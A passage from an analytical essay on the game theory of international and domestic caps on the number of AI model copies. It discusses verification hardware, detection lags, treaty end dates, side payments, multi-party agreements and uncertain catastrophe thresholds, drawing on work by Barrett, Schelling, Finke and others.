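| 0 | 15 periods |
| 2 | 10 periods |
| 3 | 6 periods |
| 3.5 | 3 periods |
| 4 | None |

More intrusive inspection shortens the detection lag, but it also makes the cap less valuable, so the lag has to be even shorter for the cap to hold. At an inspection cost of 4, the firms do no better under the cap than if it collapsed. A cap can therefore fail even if each firm would comply and both know it, because proving compliance costs more than the cap is worth.

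Aarne and Petrie's proposal would ease this problem. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would verify specific facts about the chip's work, with the owner always knowing what was being verified and able to refuse. A firm could in principle prove that it ran fewer copies than its limit without revealing what they did. Both sides would have to trust the processor, which would be difficult for rivals. Aarne and Petrie discuss designs in which each bloc supplies its own processor and the chip shuts down if their results differ. They also propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 were compromised.

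### Verification without enforcement

The same hardware could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, the chips report what they do, and states respond to a breach by other means, probably by leaving the agreement. In what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not run forbidden work, and no party can change the rules without the others' consent.

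Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than enforced rules, even though no state can abandon enforced rules overnight. With verification alone, each side can leave quickly and so can answer a breach quickly, which means the first to cheat gains little. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the locks could race ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips. In the repeated game, verification-only agreements have a short k, while enforced rules make a breach harder to start but may lengthen k once it has started.

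Aarne and Petrie say, however, that verification-only agreements would become "unstable and dangerous" if breaking the rules at scale could bring a decisive advantage or a catastrophe before others could respond. In that case, d is high even at the shortest lag. With verification in nearly real time, the decisive act might have to take only hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, which is long enough for hourly reports to catch but far too short for monthly inspections.

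Aarne and Petrie also estimate that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep two sides in an agreement, if each values winning the race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power and the first to defect has a 75 per cent chance of winning. As a rough check, if defeat counts as zero, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, against 1 for the balance of power. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe lowers that to about 1.01 if catastrophe is no worse than defeat, and to below 1 if it is somewhat worse. But if the first to defect had a 95 per cent chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe would have to be close to 30 per cent, again counting catastrophe as no worse than defeat.

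### End dates and exits

A fixed end date can destroy a cap in a prisoner's dilemma. In the last period, no later response can punish a breach, so both actors break the cap. Both foresee this in the period before, when keeping the cap therefore brings no later benefit, so they break it then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. It requires that both sides know the end date, are sure they will have no dealings after it and expect each other to reason this way.

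An assurance game doesn't unravel, because keeping the cap is a best reply to a rival that keeps it, even in the last period. In chicken, the cap can hold until close to the end. The actors can agree to take turns expanding in the last two periods, and to make anyone who breaks the cap earlier yield in both. Over those two periods, an actor that kept the cap loses 8 in total and one that cheated loses 20, while cheating in the period before gains only 2.

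Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a chance of renewal can prevent the unravelling. Suppose the parties may extend the cap indefinitely when it expires, but won't do so if one of them has discovered a breach. If a breach takes k periods to detect, cheating is most tempting k periods before expiry, because the rival finds out just as the term ends. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the chance of renewal needed to deter this rises steeply with k.

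| Detection lag | Chance of renewal needed |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 3% |
| 5 periods | 17% |
| 10 periods | 47% |
| 15 periods | 96% |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a limit on training computation last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. In the repeated game, this is much better than a fixed end date with no option to extend, provided the parties think an extension is likely. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, is mixed evidence on that point. The two countries renewed it for five years when it had one month left to run, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

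Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing to expand. Under a copy cap, a firm could buy chips, leave them idle and start its extra copies the day after the cap ended, all without breaking a rule. Its rival would foresee this and buy chips too, and each side's idle chips would make an early breach more rewarding. A limit on spare hardware in the final year would help, but the parties would have to agree to it at the start.

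Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have needed to put up a frontier data centre. He wants this notice to give the remaining parties time to stay ahead of a newcomer. A copy cap could have a shorter notice period between rivals that already own the chips, since they can start copies within days.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a withdrawal clause does little harm. An actor that gives notice loses the advantage of surprise, because its rival expands on the same day and both get −4 instead of 0. A rational actor would leave openly only if its payoffs had changed, for instance because a new government gave selection so little weight that it no longer wanted a cap. An actor that wants a temporary lead would cheat instead.

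Withdrawal is more dangerous in an assurance game, where one departure can drive out others that would have preferred to stay. For this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has unlimited duration and makes leaving difficult. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous systems afterwards, and give up its right to AI infrastructure. Such terms would make a copy cap very hard to leave, but Finke warns that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty.

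## Unequal actors and agreements among many

So far both actors have had the same payoffs. Real firms and states have different payoffs, so two parties to the same cap can be playing different games.

### One party that wants the cap and one that would cheat

Take the base numbers again, but let the first actor have w = 1 and the second w = 0.5.

| Outcome | First actor (w = 1) | Second actor (w = 0.5) |
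|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first breaks | −4 | −11 |
| Only the second breaks | −16 | 1 |
| Both break | −10 | −4 |

The second actor breaks the cap whatever the first does. The first can work this out, so it breaks the cap too and gets −10 instead of −16, just as an actor with a sceptical rival would. Reassurance cannot help, because the first actor is right to distrust the second.

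Money can persuade the second actor to keep the cap. Suppose the first actor pays the second an amount s for as long as the second keeps the cap, and stops paying if it finds a breach. If the first actor keeps the cap, the second now gets s by keeping it too and 1 by breaking it, so it does better to keep the cap whenever s is above 1. The first actor gets −s with the cap and −10 without it, so it gains from any payment below 10. Any payment between 1 and 10 therefore leaves both better off than if the cap had collapsed. At s = 3, each gains 7 compared with collapse.

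If the first actor could stop paying by breaking the cap itself, it would do so whenever s was above 4, since breaking the cap alone would otherwise lower its payoff by only 4. It should therefore owe the money as long as the second actor complies, perhaps by depositing it in advance with someone both trust. Then a payment below 7 leaves the second actor in an assurance game, because it would still break the cap if the first actor did. To keep the cap, it must be more than 50 per cent sure that the first actor will comply at s = 4, and more than 83 per cent sure at s = 2. If the payment is above 7, the second actor keeps the cap whatever the first does.

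A payment also helps against hidden breaches, but only a little, because a cheat keeps collecting it until caught. In the repeated game with δ = 0.9, a payment of 2 a period raises the longest tolerable detection lag from 15 periods to 18.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that side payments help countries divide the gains from a treaty but have almost no effect on how much cooperation they can enforce. Rich countries pay poor ones to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In Barrett's view, this mostly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay. Payments look more promising in the example above because the payer wants the cap anyway and loses nothing by withholding the money from a cheat.

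But the arrangement gives every party a reason to play down its fear of selection. An actor with w = 1 that pretended to have w = 0.5 would be paid for what it would have done anyway. The form of payment also matters, because paying in AI chips would increase the number of copies that the second actor could start on the day it cheated.

### Leaders that pause and laggards that race

Roussel and colleagues examine a different kind of inequality in their model of the race to superintelligence. The model has four variables. The capability gap is the leader's combined advantage in computing power, research progress and national income, and is 0 when the states are level. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control, C, is measured against a safe win worth 1 and can exceed 1. The fourth variable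 is uncertainty about the technology, which in the formulas reduces the effect of both a lead and a sprint, much as a low m does in the contest between copies.

Depending on these variables, the states end up in one of four worlds: preemption (both race), harmony (both pause), trust (an assurance game) or subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races).

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1). The middle columns show how bad losing control would have to be for each state to pause.

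| Gap | Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the leader does | World at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | Trust |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | Preemption |
| 0.2 | 88% | Any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | Subversion |

At a gap of 0.1, the states are in the same position as the two actors above. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever the leader does, so both race.

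At a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses. A win by an actor that races carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the overall risk is below 6 per cent, which the laggard accepts. The leader would win 62 per cent of the time despite pausing. If the leader raced too, it would win 88 per cent of the time, but the overall risk of catastrophe would rise to 15 per cent. At C = 2, the extra chance of winning doesn't justify the added risk. At this level of uncertainty, subversion can occur only if the leader would win an equal race at least 79 per cent of the time.

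A gap between states can also help them pause. At C = 5, equal states are in the world of trust, but with a gap of 0.1 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. Doubling the uncertainty between equal states lowers the cost at which both can pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, because neither can count on winning by sprinting.

Roussel and colleagues think that states' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. Both show concern, but neither made any state give up any of its lead. The model also leaves out what happens after one state succeeds, when the loser might still build a dangerous system of its own.

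### What counts as a gap when the limit is on copies

Under a cap on copies, spare hardware is the first difference between actors that matters. Suppose two firms may each run 10,000 copies, but one has chips for 80,000 and the other for 20,000. They compete for a prize of 12 with m = 1, and both have g = 2, w = 0.5, H1 = 10 and H2 = 12.

| Outcome for the firm | Chips for 80,000 | Chips for 20,000 |
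|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 0 | 0 |
| It breaks alone | 1.7 | −1 |
| It keeps alone | −7 | −9.7 |
| Both break | −0.4 | −7.6 |

The larger firm breaks the cap whatever its rival does, and the smaller firm follows. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard may race while the leader holds back. Here the owner of the most chips is the one tempted, because an equal cap takes away an advantage that it could recover in a day. The smaller firm loses far more when the cap collapses, so it would have to pay the larger one to stay. If the larger firm had chips for more than 100,000 copies, it would prefer no cap at all. (The example gives both firms the same extra output, although 70,000 more copies would surely earn more than 10,000, so it probably understates the larger firm's temptation.)

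A cap in proportion to hardware works better. If each firm may use half its chips, the limits are 40,000 and 10,000 copies, and the firms divide the prize 80 to 20, as they would with no cap. The larger firm would then gain about 3.1 in output and lead by breaching the cap alone, and the smaller firm 3.6. Both gains are below the weighted harm of 5, so both firms are in an assurance game. This cap is stable, but it locks in the larger firm's dominance and gives every firm an incentive to buy chips before the negotiators count them.

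Actors can also differ in how much each copy can do. Suppose two firms have equal hardware, but one firm's copies do half as much work. Under an equal cap, the firm with weaker models wins a third of the prize at m = 1. It would match its rival and gain 2 by doubling its copies, whereas the rival would gain only 1.6 by doubling its own. The firm with weaker models is therefore slightly more tempted to break the cap, which is closer to the pattern in the race between states.

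### An experiment on falling behind

Few people have tested such incentives on human players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

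In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. Whoever had moved furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half that in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

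A single round is a deadlock, but risk accumulates over the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent, two players who are always safe have a higher expected total payoff than two who are always unsafe. The table gives the expected totals for players who never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Game |
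|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Assurance |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Assurance |

Between 13 and about 51 per cent, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but no group played in that range. Real players could also change their choices during the game. A player whose rival always played safe could play unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and win with little risk, so always playing safe isn't an equilibrium at any of the three levels.

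Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups and found none. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses. The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so, though in the planned analysis the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for the first round.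 Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those ahead were if anything more likely to choose it again.

The players saw each other's choices after every round, which is better monitoring than any cap on copies is likely to have, and most still raced. Unlike parties to a cap, they could not talk or make agreements. The risk was also private, unlike the selection cost. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who lost the race faced no risk of one.

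### Caps with more than two parties

In the base example at w = 1, an actor keeps the cap if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its one rival will comply. Suppose there are several rivals, a single breach would spoil the cap, and the payoffs are otherwise the same. The actor then has to be more than 60 per cent sure that all of them will comply. If their decisions are independent, it needs to be about 88 per cent sure of each of four rivals, or about 94 per cent sure of each of nine. If it is only 90 per cent sure of each of nine, the chance that all nine comply is 39 per cent.

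These numbers assume that one breach does nearly all the harm. If each breach adds a little harm, a cap can survive even if some actors don't comply. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices between two actions where the result depends on how many others choose each one. For a many-person prisoner's dilemma, he defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does.

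Suppose there are ten actors, each breach of the cap lowers every actor's payoff by 2, and a breaker gains 6 however many others break it. Each actor does better by breaking the cap, whatever the others do. If all ten break it, each gets 6 − 20 = −14. If four keep it and six break it, the four each get −12, which is better than −14. Three keepers would get −14, the same as if everyone broke the cap, so k, the smallest group that gains by keeping it, is 4. The six outsiders each get −6. A member that left the group of four would get −8 instead of −12, so the group still needs a way to keep members from leaving.

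Whether k stays small as the number of actors grows depends on the kind of harm. In Schelling's lighthouse example, a few shipowners can profit from paying for a lighthouse however many others use it for free. In his whaling example, if enough outsiders hunt without limit, whalers who keep to a quota won't gain, however many of them there are. A copy cap is like the lighthouse if harm grows in proportion to the number of breaches, and like the whaling quota if a few uncapped actors can cause nearly all the harm.

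A group can also be too large. In the example, a group of seven leaves three outsiders, who would gain nothing by forming their own group. If the first group has only four members, four of the six outsiders have the same reason to form a second group, and the two groups together would restrain eight actors instead of seven.

Schelling then asks what happens if the actors belong to blocs that each decide as a unit. Two equal blocs can face harmony, assurance, chicken or a prisoner's dilemma, even though the individuals are all in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the ten actors are firms and that two governments control five each. If one government lets its five firms break the cap, each firm gains 6 but loses 10 from the harm that the five do to one another. Each government counts that harm, so both keep the cap without a treaty. They would no longer both keep it if breaking the cap alone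 also gave a bloc a lead worth more than 4 to each of its firms.

When blocs differ in size, one may keep the cap while another breaks it. A bloc of eight would lose 16 per member by breaking the cap and gain 6, so it keeps the cap whatever the others do. A bloc of two would lose 4 per member and gain 6, so it breaks the cap. The eight could get the two to keep it by contributing slightly more than 0.5 each. That would more than replace the 2 that each member of the smaller bloc would give up, and each of the eight would avoid a loss of 4.

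Punishment is also harder to target when there are more parties. Schelling notes that it matters whether an enforcer can see individual choices or only the total. Inspectors might infer from chip sales and electricity use that the world is running more copies than the treaty allows, without knowing whose they are. If the treaty has only two parties, the honest one knows at once that the other cheated. With ten, an honest party can't tell which of the others did it, and a general return to unlimited copying would punish nine innocent parties along with the guilty one.

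Even when everybody knows who cheated, the others may not want to punish the cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma between two actors, the victim gains by breaking the cap while the cheat goes back to keeping it, so its threat to do so is believable. In the example with ten, if one of the nine victims breaks the cap as punishment, it gains 4 and the other eight lose 2 each. As a group they would do better to forgive the cheat at once, and the cheat knows this. For a similar reason, Barrett rejects a standard result of game theory, that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any agreement that benefits them. The result assumes that players never renegotiate, but states often do. If players can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible among three or more. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the most, since a larger temptation to cheat needs a larger punishment,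 which hurts the punishers more.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) used two models of treaties without an outside enforcer, and found that such treaties could do little to improve on the absence of cooperation when many countries share a resource. Roussel and colleagues justify modeling only two players on the grounds that the computing power and talent needed for superintelligence are concentrated. Running copies takes much less of both. Anyone with chips can run a model that its developer has published, so a copy cap may need many more parties than a limit on training.

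### Dangers with a known or unknown threshold

The prospects for agreement improve if harm begins at a threshold that everyone can locate. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" then, provided that avoiding the threshold is worth enough to the countries. Each country knows that exceeding its own limit would cause the disaster.

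In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with volunteers in the laboratory. Groups facing a known threshold almost always avoided crossing it. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. A later study, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

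The same thing could happen with the critical agent population size that Crawley and Tanaka modelled, if the parties' agents worked together. Suppose that ten actors run 10,000 copies each, that an actor that breaks the cap doubles its number and gains 6, and that every actor loses 10 if the total passes the critical size. If everyone knows that this size is just above 100,000, a lone breaker loses 4 overall, so nobody wants to be first. If the size is equally likely to be anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000, a lone breaker adds only a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so it expects to lose 1 and gain 6. The same reasoning applies to all ten, so the total reaches 200,000 and disaster is certain.

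The cap holds in this example only if the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 17,000 copies. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a similar dividing line, with collective action succeeding when uncertainty is small and failing when it is large, and their laboratory groups behaved as predicted. Setting the cap well below the lowest estimate of the critical size makes everybody safer but doesn't remove the temptation to exceed it, because a small breach then does no harm. Better estimates might therefore do more to make a cap hold than lowering the cap would.

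### Firms under one government and states under none

Schelling's title refers to ice hockey players who went without helmets in the 1960s, partly because they feared a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One told *Newsweek*, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them." Firms in one country have something like a league, because their government can make rules and punish firms that break them.

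A fine works like the payment at the start of this section, except that the cheat pays it. In the prisoner's dilemma at w = 0.5, a fine above 1 removes the temptation to break the cap when the rival keeps it, and a fine above 7 makes keeping the cap better even if the rival breaks it. If inspectors catch only one breach in five, those fines have to be above 5 and 35. In the example with ten actors, a fine above 4 that is certain to be imposed makes each firm comply whatever it expects the other nine to do, so it no longer needs to be 94 per cent sure that each of them will comply.

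A government can also demand records, enter data centres and withdraw a firm's licence. But it cannot collect more in fines than a firm owns, so fines are a weaker deterrent to a company that expects to win an enormous prize. If foreign rivals are not under the cap, the government may also hesitate to enforce it, because the expansion it would be punishing might help the country keep its lead, and firms could move their copies to data centres abroad.

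Barrett stresses that a state can decline to join a treaty, and can usually leave one after giving notice, so a treaty has to deter staying out as well as cheating. He regards staying out as the harder problem. If the other states can credibly threaten a punishment severe enough to keep a state in, that threat will also deter smaller breaches by members. He criticises the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases for working out targets and timetables before asking what they could enforce. Parties to a copy cap could easily make the same mistake by arguing over a limit of 10,000 or 12,000 copies before they agree on what happens to a state that refuses to sign.

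They might also have to choose between a strict cap with few members and a loose one with many. Barrett favours loose agreements with many members for problems such as climate change, where the total cost falls as more countries take part. Broad membership matters even more if one uncapped actor can do most of the harm from selection. In that case, a loose cap that every major power accepts may be better than a strict one that two of them reject.

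The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for enforcement without a government. Its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and hinted at the same for Russia when it seemed likely to miss its obligations. Barrett thinks the threat was believable mainly because of leakage, the tendency of production to move to countries outside the treaty. Members that cut output had a reason to keep outsiders' chemicals off their markets, so carrying out the threat would have been in their interest.

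Copies could leak just as readily. A threat by capped countries to block AI services from uncapped ones should be believable, because carrying it out would also protect their own firms' sales. The threat would work less well against other exports. Barrett considers trade sanctions impractical for climate change because nearly every product causes some emissions and nobody can calculate how much each one causes. Customs officers would have the same trouble working out how much uncapped copies had contributed to the design of a car or a drug.
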